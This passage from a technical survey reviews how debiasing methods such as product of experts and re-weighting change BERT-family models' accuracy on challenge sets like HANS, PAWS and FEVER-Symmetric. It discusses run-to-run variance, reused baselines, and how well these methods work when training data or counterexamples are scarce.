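On FEVER-Symmetric, a fact-verification test in which the claim alone does not help predict the label, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3% using a product of experts with a claim-only biased model. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER data also rose slightly, from 86.0% to 86.5%. Debiased focal loss reached 64.0% on FEVER-Symmetric but lowered accuracy on the ordinary data by three points.

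Other groups found about half that gain or less. Utama and colleagues, who also used a claim-only biased model, raised accuracy from 57.9% to 61.7%, and Sanh and colleagues raised it from 55.1% to 60.0% with TinyBERT. In both cases, accuracy on ordinary FEVER data fell by two to four points. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained their biased model jointly with BERT, which might explain part of the difference, but nobody has isolated the cause. The test also has only about 700 pairs, so a single accuracy near 60% has a standard error of nearly two points.

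The gains are smaller on the hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI, which contain the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Ordinary BERT already scores about 80% on hard SNLI, so it has less room to improve there than on the non-entailments in HANS. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised this to 82.2% with a product of experts and to 83.0% with debiased focal loss. On the hard part of the MNLI test set, their product of experts improved accuracy by about one point. Utama and colleagues raised accuracy there from 76.8% to 79.8%, but their accuracy on the MNLI development set fell by 0.8 points.

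With TinyBERT as the biased model, Sanh and colleagues found that switching from ordinary training to the product of experts lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 78.1% on hard SNLI and from 77.0% to 76.5% on hard MNLI. Adding the ordinary loss to the product's loss raised accuracy on both subsets to less than a point above ordinary training. TinyBERT gets 47% of hard MNLI right, well above chance, so training with the product probably weakens some of the skill that the hard subset tests.

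A biased model mostly helps against the shortcut it captures. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested this on HANS and on hard MNLI from the mismatched development set:

| Biased model in the product | Hard MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis-only | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Overlap and syntax features | 77.9 | 66.3 |
| Both | 78.6 | 68.0 |

Using both biased models gave most of the benefit of each. In He and colleagues' experiments, a hypothesis-only biased model greatly improved BERT on HANS, even though it cannot detect word overlap. The gain was smaller than with hand-made features, as they had expected, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' hypothesis-only result differed even in direction.

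He and colleagues also used "stress tests", which append phrases such as "and false is not true" to one of the sentences, adding a negation word or reducing the word overlap without changing the label. BERT rarely recognises entailment in such pairs. They scored its performance on entailment with F1, which combines the share of entailments the model finds with the share of its *entailment* answers that are right. On the negation test, F1 rose from 2.4 to 17.9 with the bag-of-words biased model, but only to 4.3 with the hand-made one, although the hand-made features include the presence of "not". He and colleagues think the odd phrases disturb the model in ways unrelated to the shortcut.

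In paraphrase detection, the debiased models improve a lot on PAWS but remain poor. Ordinary BERT scores 91.0% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS. In Jeon and colleagues' comparison, re-weighting with a shallow model reaches 57.4% on PAWS and the bias experts reach 58.1%, but each method lowers the QQP score by four to six points. Since about 31% of the PAWS pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%.

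### Variation between runs

Fine-tuning BERT twice on the same data gives different models, because the order of the examples and the starting weights of the output layer are random. Across Sanh and colleagues' six runs of ordinary training, the standard deviation was 0.3 points on MNLI but 6.2 points on the non-entailments in HANS, so a run's MNLI score barely helps predict how well it will do on HANS.

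Debiasing does not remove the variation between training runs and may increase it. Clark and colleagues found that results on HANS varied a lot and suspected that the ensemble's extra complexity made this worse. Sanh and colleagues' product of experts with some ordinary loss added averaged 66% on the lexical overlap non-entailments, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so a run scoring 46% or 86% would not be unusual.

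A stable overall score can hide large differences between runs. In Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments, debiased focal loss had a standard deviation over four runs of only 0.2 points on HANS as a whole, but for individual rules it was 4 to 5 points on entailments and 3 to 9 points on non-entailments. Accuracy on the two halves must have moved in opposite directions, with some runs answering *entailment* more often than others.

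The gain over ordinary training is too large to be explained by random seeds. Utama and colleagues ran every experiment five times, because McCoy and colleagues had found that HANS scores vary between runs. On HANS, ordinary BERT averaged 61.1% with a standard deviation of 1.1, and product of experts averaged 69.2% with a standard deviation of 2.6. The 8.1-point difference is about six times its standard error. Most differences between debiasing methods are one to three points, and the evidence for those is much weaker.

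### Settings chosen with the challenge set

Few challenge sets come with separate data for choosing settings, so Clark and colleagues tuned the learned mixin's penalty using the same challenge-set scores they then reported. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues did the same for one version of debiased focal loss, which added 2.7 points on HANS, as much as the gaps between most methods in the table. The learned mixin scored only 64.9% on HANS when Utama and colleagues used Clark and colleagues' penalty without further tuning.

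Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on 12 other test sets. The product of experts beat ordinary training on ten of them, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, and did slightly worse on the two from MNLI, whose artifacts resemble SNLI's. For each test set, however, they chose the strength of the biased model using labelled development data from the same source. The gains therefore apply to users who have such data, and most are under one point. Sanh and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with TinyBERT and got a gain of 4.4 points on a dataset made from science questions and a loss of 6.1 points on the GLUE benchmark's diagnostic set.

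Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add only one new setting, the exponent $\alpha$ that controls the re-weighting of the bias experts. The value they used for MNLI, 0.2, also has the best score in their graph of HANS results. They calculate that HANS accuracy varies less with $\alpha$ (variance 0.99) than with the corresponding settings in earlier methods (1.10 to 8.80).

### Baselines that do not match

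The size of a gain depends on the baseline score, which varies more than it should between experiments. Ordinary BERT got about 12% of the non-entailments right in the tests that introduced HANS, but 25% to 27% in the experiments by Sanh et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al.

He and colleagues started from an even lower baseline. Ordinary BERT had an overall accuracy of about 52% on HANS, and DRiFt with hand-made features reached about 69%. I calculated these accuracies from the F1 scores they report for each label, which is possible because HANS has equal numbers of both labels. The 17-point gain is much larger than Clark and colleagues' 5.5, but the two debiased models end within a point of each other. The debiased BERT was also trained for eight passes through the data instead of four, which may account for some of the gain.

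FEVER-Symmetric has two versions. Utama and colleagues tested on both, and ordinary BERT scored 57.9% on the first and 64.4% on the second. The product of experts raised these scores by 3.8 and 1.1 points, respectively. Papers often report one version without discussing the other, so if a reader compares a debiased model's score on the second version with ordinary BERT's score on the first, most of the apparent gain will come from the change of test.

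Sanh and colleagues also miscopy two earlier results. They list the FEVER development accuracy of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts as 84.46% instead of 86.46%, which turns a small gain into a loss. On the SQuAD passages with misleading sentences, they give Clark and colleagues' product of experts a score of 57.64 instead of 47.17.

### Comparisons in 2025

New methods are still compared with product of experts and re-weighting, but the newer papers reuse old scores for these baselines. Li and colleagues compare DBR with results from Utama and colleagues' 2020 paper on unknown biases. DBR masks influential words and trains the model to give similar predictions without them.

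| Training method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Re-weighting | 81.4 | 68.6 | 85.2 | 57.4 |
| Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 | – | – |
| DBR | 84.5 | 68.6 | 90.7 | 41.8 |

In Li and colleagues' table, DBR and re-weighting have the same score on HANS, and a method that learns a mask over BERT's weights has 68.7%, although the paper says DBR does better there than all the other debiasing methods. DBR's advantage is that it loses no accuracy on MNLI, but this advantage depends on which earlier result is used for re-weighting. Clark and colleagues' version scored 83.5% on MNLI and 69.2% on HANS. Compared with that version, DBR is one point better on MNLI and slightly worse on HANS. On PAWS, DBR is far behind re-weighting, though it keeps almost all of BERT's accuracy on QQP.

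Even the row for ordinary training seems to be a copy. Its scores on MNLI, hard MNLI, HANS, FEVER and the first version of FEVER-Symmetric match, after rounding, those Sanh and colleagues published in 2020. Jeon and colleagues' ordinary BERT also matches Sanh and colleagues' on all six parts of HANS. If these scores were copied, papers from 2020, 2023 and 2025 have all measured their gains against the same six runs. That makes the papers easier to compare with each other, but a new method's measured gain then includes the effect of any difference in training setup.

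In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) target several unknown shortcuts at once without using a biased model. They train one copy of BERT with an extra penalty on confident mistakes, then a second copy that learns from the first. While training the second copy, they hide a random part of its attention weights, which determine how much each word influences the others, so that it cannot always rely on the same few words. They report 70.7% on HANS, compared with 69.2% for re-weighting, 67.9% for the product of experts and 61.5% for ordinary training. The re-weighting and product-of-experts scores match those of Clark and colleagues (2019).

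MiMu's lead over re-weighting is 1.5 points, which is within the usual variation between runs. On ordinary data, MiMu gains 0.4 points on the mismatched MNLI set but falls from 84.2% to 83.2% on the matched set, a slightly larger loss than re-weighting's 0.7 points. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless say that MiMu keeps its accuracy on ordinary data.

A mismatched baseline distorts their PAWS comparison. Their ordinary BERT gets 23.2% of the non-paraphrases right and the product of experts 49.9%, an apparent gain of 26.7 points. Utama and colleagues reported the same 49.9% in 2020, but against an ordinary BERT that scored 9.8%, a gain of 40.1 points. On true paraphrases, the product of experts appears to lose 14.2 points against the first baseline, compared with 25.9 against the second.

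### Models other than BERT-base

Experiments with weaker models suggest that the main model needs other useful features to rely on once training stops rewarding the shortcut. Clark et al. trained a recurrent network, without BERT's pretraining, on the same data. The product of experts raised its HANS accuracy from 50.6% to 53.7% but lowered its MNLI accuracy by 2.1 points. BERT gained 5.5 points on HANS and lost 1.3 on MNLI. He et al. likewise found that BERT did best of their three main models after debiasing, and suggest that pretraining on large amounts of text makes a model more robust by itself.

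Models larger than BERT-base would not necessarily gain more, because a better pretrained model may also do better on challenge sets after ordinary training, which would leave less to gain. The 2025 comparisons do not settle the question. MiMu's experiments include a larger model, ViT-Large, but it classifies images, and Zhao and colleagues did not try a product of experts on it. Li and colleagues designed DBR for models fine-tuned in the same way as BERT and left prompted language models such as Llama 2 to future work.

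## What happens when training data are scarce?

All the gains described so far on HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric came from training sets of more than 100,000 examples. Most people with a new task have far fewer. Training data can be scarce because there are few examples in total, or because there are many examples but few counterexamples.

A small random sample usually has both problems. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 MNLI training pairs in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise but the label is not entailment. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, probably because they used a stricter rule for matching words. A random sample of 1,536 MNLI pairs therefore contains one to three counterexamples on average, and a sample of 48 usually contains none.

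No published experiment appears to compare a product of experts or a re-weighted model with ordinary training at several training-set sizes. The argument that these methods lose their advantage on small datasets therefore relies largely on indirect evidence, from experiments in which the counterexamples are deleted or outnumbered and from few-shot studies of models trained without debiasing.

### Deleting the counterexamples

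Tu and colleagues removed data from MNLI in two ways. They deleted either the non-entailment pairs with the highest share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise, or the same number of pairs at random. They then fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in the ordinary way, with five random seeds.

Deleting training examples at random did not change accuracy on HANS. Deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered it steadily. Once 6.4% of the data had been removed this way, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance, no better than models without pretraining, although about 368,000 examples remained. A training set can therefore be very large and still have too few counterexamples.

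How many counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern it has to learn. Among models trained on all of MNLI, accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5% for BERT-base to 77.1% for RoBERTa-large. Among models trained on QQP, accuracy on PAWS rose only from 36.1% to 39.5% between the same two models. Tu and colleagues found 247 training pairs in QQP that share all their words but are not paraphrases, and suspected that this was too few. To check, they trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each challenge set. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS the models struggled to reach 90% even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2) and have more complicated grammar. HANS also comes from only 30 templates, so a model can learn its patterns from a few instances of each.

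Models also learn counterexamples slowly. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, its average accuracy on held-out data stopped rising after about five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments kept rising until about the tenth. Training usually stops when average accuracy levels off, so models miss some of the benefit of the counterexamples.

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, instead concluded that counterexamples do not play the main role in debiasing. They studied a two-stage method that trains a model on all of MNLI, then continues on about 66,000 "forgettable" examples, which a bag-of-words model never learned or learned once and then forgot. The second stage raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 63.9% to 73.8%. When all 782 fully overlapping non-entailments were removed from that stage, accuracy was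 still 71.7%.

However, the model had already seen those 782 pairs in the first stage, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model never sees a counterexample. Removing 6,350 non-entailments with at least 80% overlap lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 69.7% to 60.8% but raised its accuracy on entailments from 88.1% to 95.9%, so the overall score also shows only part of the effect.

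*Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (2022) proves that when one label is rare in training but as common as the other at test time, no training method can guarantee an excess error below a lower bound proportional to $1/n^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples with the rare label. Halving this bound takes eight times as many rare-label examples, however many common-label examples there are. This is a worst-case result for very flexible classifiers, so it does not predict specific scores for BERT.

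### Planting a token that reveals the label

Experiments with a planted token, or cheating feature, come closer to testing how a product of experts performs when there are few counterexamples. Researchers can make counterexamples as rare as they like by raising the cheating rate, which is the probability that the token reveals the label.

In the SNLI experiment described earlier, where a prefix on each hypothesis named a label, He and colleagues used all 549,367 training pairs. Ordinary training coped well with low cheating rates, but its accuracy fell sharply above about 0.6. At a rate of 0.9, DRiFt lost far less accuracy than ordinary training did. Counterexamples were still plentiful at that rate. The prefix gave the correct label on 90% of pairs and a random label on the other 10%, and about two-thirds of the random labels were wrong, so about 37,000 pairs had a wrong prefix.

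He and colleagues also considered an ideal biased model, which predicts the label perfectly wherever the prefix gives it away and is undecided everywhere else. In a product with this model, the main model learns nothing from the first group of examples and trains normally on the second, which is the same as deleting the first group. Deleting those examples worked much better than ordinary training, but accuracy also fell at high cheating rates, even though the remaining data contained no shortcut. He and colleagues attribute the fall to the shrinking training set, which has only about 55,000 examples left at a rate of 0.9. Even a perfect biased model would therefore leave the main model short of data.

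No real biased model can match this ideal, because a prefix that is right by design looks the same as one that is right or wrong by chance. A classifier that sees only the prefix gives the prefix's label a probability of about 0.93 in both cases. Another reason DRiFt did worse than the deletion is that its hypothesis-only model had learned legitimate features, which the main model then could not learn fully.

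Sanh and colleagues ran a smaller version of the experiment on the first 20,000 examples of MNLI. The token was "0", "1" or "2", one for each label, and it always stood for either the correct label or a wrong one. They trained both TinyBERT, the biased model, and BERT-base, the main model, on these examples and tested them on the matched development set.

Once the cheating rate reached 0.6, ordinary BERT lost accuracy faster than BERT trained with a product of experts. Near a rate of 1, the accuracy of the product-trained model dropped as well. Sanh and colleagues call this a "few-shot regime" because the main model has very few examples left on which the token is wrong. The training set contains 2,000 such examples at a rate of 0.9 and would contain 200 at 0.99.

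The test was probably harsher than Sanh and colleagues describe. They write that the token in the test data was random, but TinyBERT's accuracy fell to 0% at a rate of 0.9. A model that followed a random token would still be right a third of the time, so the test token probably always indicated a wrong label. This would exaggerate the fall in accuracy for every model that used the token, including the debiased one.

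Both experiments support the conclusion that a product of experts helps when a moderate share of the examples contradict the shortcut, and that the benefit shrinks as that share approaches zero. They do not show how many counterexamples are enough, because they used different datasets, biased models and tokens, and neither varied the size of the training set while holding the cheating rate constant.

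Natural shortcuts are also much rarer than a token planted in every example. A random sample of 20,000 MNLI pairs would contain about 13 counterexamples to the overlap shortcut by McCoy and colleagues' count, or 37 by Tu and colleagues'. With a planted token, there would be so few counterexamples only if the cheating rate were above 0.998. The comparison is rough because the overlap shortcut applies to few pairs and is wrong on about a tenth of them, while the token appears in every pair and is almost never wrong.

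### Fine-tuning on 48 to 1,536 examples

In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) studied the other kind of scarcity, few examples in total. They used RoBERTa-large with prompting. RoBERTa learns during pretraining to fill in missing words, so they rewrote each sentence pair as the premise with a question mark, then a gap, then the hypothesis. "Yes" in the gap means entailment, "maybe" means neutral and "no" means contradiction. The model can therefore answer before it has seen any labelled examples (zero-shot), and fine-tuning starts from those answers.

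They fine-tuned the model on 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 examples per label, which for NLI is 48 to 1,536 examples in total. To account for chance in the choice of examples, they drew five random samples of each size and reported the median. They did the same for SNLI and QQP. The challenge set for SNLI was the Scramble Test, which contains pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with the two people swapped.

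The table gives the results with 512 examples per label. The figures for QQP and PAWS are F1 scores, and the rest are accuracy in percent.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the prompt | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the pretrained weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
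| The same, with the first 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with a new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Fine-tuning on 1,536 pairs raised MNLI accuracy by 33 points and lowered HANS accuracy by 8 points. On the lexical overlap part of HANS, the fine-tuned model labeled almost every pair as entailment, so it classified all of the entailments correctly but fewer than 10% of the non-entailments.

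The zero-shot scores make the model look more robust than it is, because guessing gets 50% on HANS, which has two labels, but only about 33% on MNLI, which has three. The model's 62.6% on HANS is about 13 points above guessing, while its 51.1% on MNLI is about 18 points above. So before fine-tuning, the model had only a modest ability to avoid being misled by word overlap, and fine-tuning removed more than half of that ability.

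More data of the same kind eventually seems to fix the problem. Tu and colleagues trained the same architecture on all of MNLI and got 89.1% on MNLI and 77.1% on HANS. From 1,536 to 392,702 examples, MNLI accuracy rises by only 5 points, while HANS accuracy rises by 22. The two groups used different training procedures, so the exact figures are not comparable, but the gap is large. A few hundred examples per label give good in-distribution accuracy but are far too few to teach the model when the shortcut fails.

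A larger training set also means more training steps, which could have caused the fall in HANS accuracy. To separate the two effects, Utama and colleagues trained on 32 examples per label for 10 to 50 passes, and on 512 per label for one to nine passes. In both cases, accuracy on the HANS non-entailments dropped almost at once and then stayed level. At the same number of steps, the model trained on 32 examples per label had the higher HANS score. Utama and colleagues conclude that the number of examples matters more than the number of steps, and suggest that a larger sample contains more pairs that favour the shortcut.

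The pattern also appeared with other prompts and models. With three other prompts, HANS accuracy fell from about 62% to between 52.7% and 56.0%. Smaller models did worse throughout. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 63.2% on MNLI but fell from 55.9% to 50.1% on HANS, about what a model gets by always answering entailment. Ordinary fine-tuning with a new output layer, the method used in most debiasing work, was unstable with small samples. As the sample grew, the model went straight from nearly random answers to predicting entailment for almost every overlapping pair.

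Utama and colleagues treat the loss as forgetting. Pretraining had taught the model something useful about word order, and a small, one-sided sample overwrote it. Their remedy is to penalise changes to the pretrained weights:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{FT}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, $\theta_i$ is a weight of the model and $\theta_i^*$ is its value after pretraining. The factor $\alpha$ rises during training, so the penalty matters most at the start. The coefficient $\lambda$ is set to 5,000.

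The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, but only about a third of the loss on PAWS and on the Scramble Test. It lowered the score on MNLI by 1.6 points and the scores on the other two datasets by less. The gain was largest with about 32 examples per label. Freezing the first 18 layers had a similar effect on HANS but lowered the MNLI score by 7.8 points, and on the Scramble Test it did worse than fine-tuning the whole model.

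Utama and colleagues demonstrate the problem that a product of experts or re-weighting would have to solve in this setting, and show that a method with no biased model can solve part of it. They tested neither of those two methods.

### Balanced samples

If small samples cause problems only because they lack counterexamples, adding counterexamples should fix this. Rajaee and colleagues tested the idea with BERT and the same kind of prompt, using three random seeds. They compared training on random samples from MNLI with training on samples that balanced each label across four levels of word overlap: complete, at least half, less than half and none.

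The table gives accuracy in percent. The HANS figures are for entailments and non-entailments separately.

| Examples per label | MNLI, random | HANS, random | MNLI, balanced | HANS, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 / 53.1 | – | – |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 / 34.4 | 44.1 | 95.6 / 9.3 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 / 3.3 | 45.7 | 82.2 / 21.5 |
| 64 | 49.6 | 99.4 / 1.1 | 45.2 | 69.8 / 35.1 |
| 128 | 52.7 | 99.9 / 0.1 | 48.0 | 95.7 / 7.7 |
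| 256 | 56.4 | 98.1 / 3.3 | 51.3 | 84.9 / 17.5 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100.0 / 0.1 | 53.2 | 86.8 / 15.8 |

BERT showed no strong preference for either label before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 32 random examples per label, it labeled nearly every HANS pair as entailment, although its MNLI accuracy had risen by only five points. The model thus learned the shortcut long before it had learned much of the task.

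Balancing reduced this tendency at every size except the smallest, but the improvement is mostly a change in how often BERT answers *entailment*. Overall HANS accuracy with balanced samples stayed between 51.2% and 52.5%, so the model was hardly better at telling entailment from non-entailment. Balancing also lowered the MNLI score by 8 points at the largest size. If each level of overlap supplied a quarter of the sample, the largest balanced sample had over a hundred fully overlapping non-entailments, compared with one to three in a random sample. For a model of BERT's size, a small training set was not enough even when counterexamples made up a large part of it.

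The results varied widely between runs. With 512 balanced examples per label, the standard deviation on the non-entailments was 16.5 points, larger than the average.

### Low-overlap pairs

Rajaee and colleagues also found that plentiful counterexamples do not guarantee that a product of experts will work. These experiments used all of MNLI, with TinyBERT as the biased model and three seeds. The product raised BERT's accuracy on HANS non-entailments from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered it on entailments from 98.5% to 71.6%. It also gained 14.7 points on WANLI, a set of pairs that GPT-3 wrote and people filtered, so its benefit extended beyond the template sentences in HANS.

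They then sorted all of SNLI by word overlap and tested the MNLI-trained models on each part. Ordinary BERT got 99.7% of entailments right when every hypothesis word occurred in the premise, but only 55.5% when fewer than a fifth did. "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", for example, though they share no words. On non-entailments, BERT's accuracy rose from 13.3% at full overlap to 96.7% at the lowest overlap. BERT had learned a second shortcut, that low overlap means no entailment. HANS cannot be used to detect this shortcut because all its pairs overlap completely.

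None of the three debiasing methods tested, including product of experts, did noticeably better than ordinary training on entailments with low word overlap. Such pairs are not especially scarce in MNLI. The 66,000 forgettable examples alone include 1,801 entailments with at most 20% overlap, more than twice the number of fully overlapping non-entailments. Since debiasing had helped with those rarer non-entailments, the number of counterexamples alone cannot determine whether it works.

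### Choosing which examples to keep

Training on less data could even help if the right examples remain. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, tried several ways of choosing a subset of MNLI. One method sorts examples by how confident a model is in their correct labels as training proceeds. The model's confidence stays low on "hard" examples, which are the natural place to look for counterexamples.

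Bhargava and colleagues trained first on a set of easy examples, because a model given only hard ones learned poorly, and then added growing shares of the hard ones. With about 25% of MNLI, RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS. Adding another 13% of the data made it lose its accuracy on HANS. No amount of data gave BERT-base good results on both, although its hard examples had been chosen using its own training record. With examples of intermediate difficulty, RoBERTa-large improved on HANS after 5% of the data but lost the improvement before it reached 60% on MNLI.

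In a second approach, they sought more varied training data by grouping the MNLI pairs into 512 clusters of similar examples and drawing from as many clusters as possible. They compared this with random sampling at ten sample sizes, with five seeds. With about 39,000 pairs or more, BERT-base still predicted *entailment* for most of HANS under both sampling methods.

In a further test, they fine-tuned only adapters, small components added to RoBERTa-large, on 1,024 examples. The text does not make entirely clear which scores belong to which sample, but the figures fit their conclusion only if the varied sample gave 85% on MNLI and 57.5% on HANS, and the random one 80.7% and 67.8%. Choosing examples that represent MNLI well would then have made the model better at MNLI but more dependent on that dataset's artifacts.

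These results are only loosely relevant to product of experts. The one explicit debiasing method that Bhargava and colleagues tested, HEX, removes from the main model's internal representation whatever a simpler model can capture. In a single run trained on MNLI, it scored 56% on MNLI and 51% on HANS. Product of experts does not fail this way with a training set of that size.

### A test on parts of SQuAD

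The closest thing to a direct test of a product of experts on restricted data comes from question answering. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) trained three models on subsets of SQuAD in which every answer lies in the same sentence of its passage, for example the third. A model can then learn to look only at that sentence, and the training data contain no counterexamples to this shortcut.

The plain product did much worse than the learned mixin, in which the main model decides for each example how much the biased model should count. On the ordinary development set, the mixin scored higher for every model and every subset, with differences ranging from 53.8 against 18.4 to 73.3 against 72.4. This shortcut gives only the sentence containing the answer, so the models could still learn from each example how to find the exact words. That may be why debiasing could help here, whereas a token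 that was always right reduced He and colleagues' models to guessing.

This is evidence that the plain product can be a poor choice when no training example contradicts the shortcut. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training set size, because each subset is smaller than SQuAD but also has a different distribution of answers, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

Debiasing may suit teams better when they have a large biased dataset and only a little data of their own, because the large dataset can supply the counterexamples. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) describes two training methods that make NLI models resist dataset artifacts. Models trained with them on a large biased dataset made better use of small amounts of data from a second dataset than the baseline did, especially when the two datasets had different artifacts. Neither method is a product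 of experts or re-weighting, so the result shows only that debiasing is compatible with a small target dataset.

### How many runs a fair test would need

Anyone running the missing experiment will have to deal with large random variation between training runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports 100 runs of BERT with the same MNLI training data. Scores on MNLI's development set were nearly identical, but accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments in HANS ranged from 5% to 55%.

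Training code also affects the results. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on all of MNLI using two programs with similar settings, and its average accuracy on HANS was 54% with one and 69% with the other. That difference is larger than most debiasing methods produce. A comparison across training-set sizes would therefore need a baseline without debiasing at every size, trained with the same code as the debiased models.

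With small samples, results also vary with which examples each run draws. Rajaee and colleagues found a standard deviation of 16.5 points for non-entailments at 512 balanced examples per label. With that much variation, a 10-point gain would equal twice its standard error only after about 22 runs of each method. The few-shot studies described here used three to five runs.

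## Why do these methods need so many examples?

Four mechanisms could explain why debiasing needs large training sets:

- Shrinking the influence of examples that the shortcut solves leaves less data to learn from.
- A small sample may contain too few counterexamples.
- The biased model can memorise a small training set, and its predictions then no longer separate the two kinds of example.
- A large network that fits every training example can reach nearly the same solution whatever weights the examples had.

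Experiments directly support the shortage of counterexamples as an explanation. They also show that weights lose their effect in networks trained for an unusually long time. The evidence for the other two mechanisms is weaker and consists mostly of arithmetic, argument and results on large datasets or images.

### Less usable data

The effective sample size is easiest to derive for an average. If $n$ measurements are independent and equally noisy, with variance $\sigma^2$, a weighted average of them has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. A plain average of $m$ measurements has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of equally weighted measurements that would be as informative:

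$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, of which 900 fit the shortcut and 100 are counterexamples. In the earlier worked example, the weights were 0.1 for examples that fit the shortcut and 0.95 for counterexamples. With these weights, the sum of the weights is 185 and the sum of their squares is 99.25, so the effective sample size is about 345. A more confident biased model might produce weights of 0.01 and 0.995, which reduce the effective sample size to about 119. Debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ reduces it to about 121 even with the less confident biased model. As the weight on the 900 examples approaches zero, the effective sample size approaches 100, the number of counterexamples.

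A product of experts has no fixed weights, but the strength of its push on each example can serve as that example's weight. With the pushes calculated earlier (0.04 when the biased model is certain and right, 0.90 when it is certain and wrong), the effective sample size is about 193.

The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to training a network. A high value can also mean that re-weighting has no effect. If all 1,000 examples fit the shortcut, each has a weight of 0.1 and the effective sample size is 1,000, but re-weighting is then the same as ordinary training.

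The proportional loss is the same at every training set size, so 100,000 examples with the same mix would be worth about 34,500, which is still plenty for fine-tuning BERT. The loss matters more for small training sets because accuracy still rises steeply with each added example. In the few-shot experiments with BERT described earlier, cutting the number of random examples per label from 512 to 128 lowered MNLI accuracy from 61.4% to 52.7%.

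Several researchers who developed these methods acknowledge the problem, including Clark and colleagues in 2019. He and colleagues gave it as one reason why DRiFt loses accuracy on ordinary test data. Utama and colleagues expect a shallow biased model to make the problem worse, because such a model captures several shortcuts at once and so marks more examples as easy. Their product of experts scored 80.7% on MNLI with a shallow model, compared with 83.0% for Clark and colleagues' version, which targeted only word overlap. The two scores come from different training setups, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

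He et al. also tested the extreme case of deleting every training example that the biased model got right and training on the rest. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Biased model used for the deletion | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.8 | 84.5 |
| Hypothesis-only | 71.2 | 65.5 |
| Hand-made features | 46.3 | 51.7 |
| Bag of words | 35.8 | 54.9 |

Having less data can hardly explain the fall from 90.8% to 71.2%. The hypothesis-only model gets 61.8% of the SNLI test set right. If it does about as well on the training set, roughly 210,000 pairs remain after the deletion. In the few-shot experiments described earlier, RoBERTa-large reached 88.1% on SNLI with only 1,536 pairs. RoBERTa-large is a stronger model than BERT-base, but that can hardly explain why BERT-base scored 17 points lower with over a hundred times as much data.

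A better explanation is that the hypotheses in the remaining pairs point to the wrong label, so a model trained only on those pairs can learn the shortcut in reverse. When the deletions were based on the bag-of-words model, the two main models older than BERT scored 27.1% and 22.2% on SNLI, well below chance. BERT, trained on MNLI with the same kind of deletion, labeled nearly every lexical overlap pair in HANS *non-entailment*. The deletion experiment therefore shows that a model needs the easy examples, but mainly because they keep the sample balanced.

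### Too few counterexamples

Re-weighting can increase the influence of counterexamples in the training data, but it cannot supply missing ones. Tu and colleagues found that deleting high-overlap non-entailment pairs from MNLI lowered accuracy on HANS, while deleting the same number of random pairs did not.

They found the same for paraphrases. BERT trained on QQP together with several related datasets scored 45.9% on PAWS, compared with 36.1% after training on QQP alone. Deleting 228 QQP pairs in which the two questions have exactly the same words but different meanings lowered the PAWS score to 38.2%, while deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Accuracy on QQP was 91.3% in both cases. So about one training pair in 1,600 accounted for most of the gain from the additional datasets.

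The results on HANS also follow the number of counterexamples in MNLI. About 85% of the 727 that Tu and colleagues counted contradict the lexical overlap rule, leaving only about 110 for the subsequence and constituent rules together. After ordinary training, BERT-base scored 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on constituents and 52.7% on subsequences. The rules may also differ in difficulty, so the counts may not explain the whole pattern.

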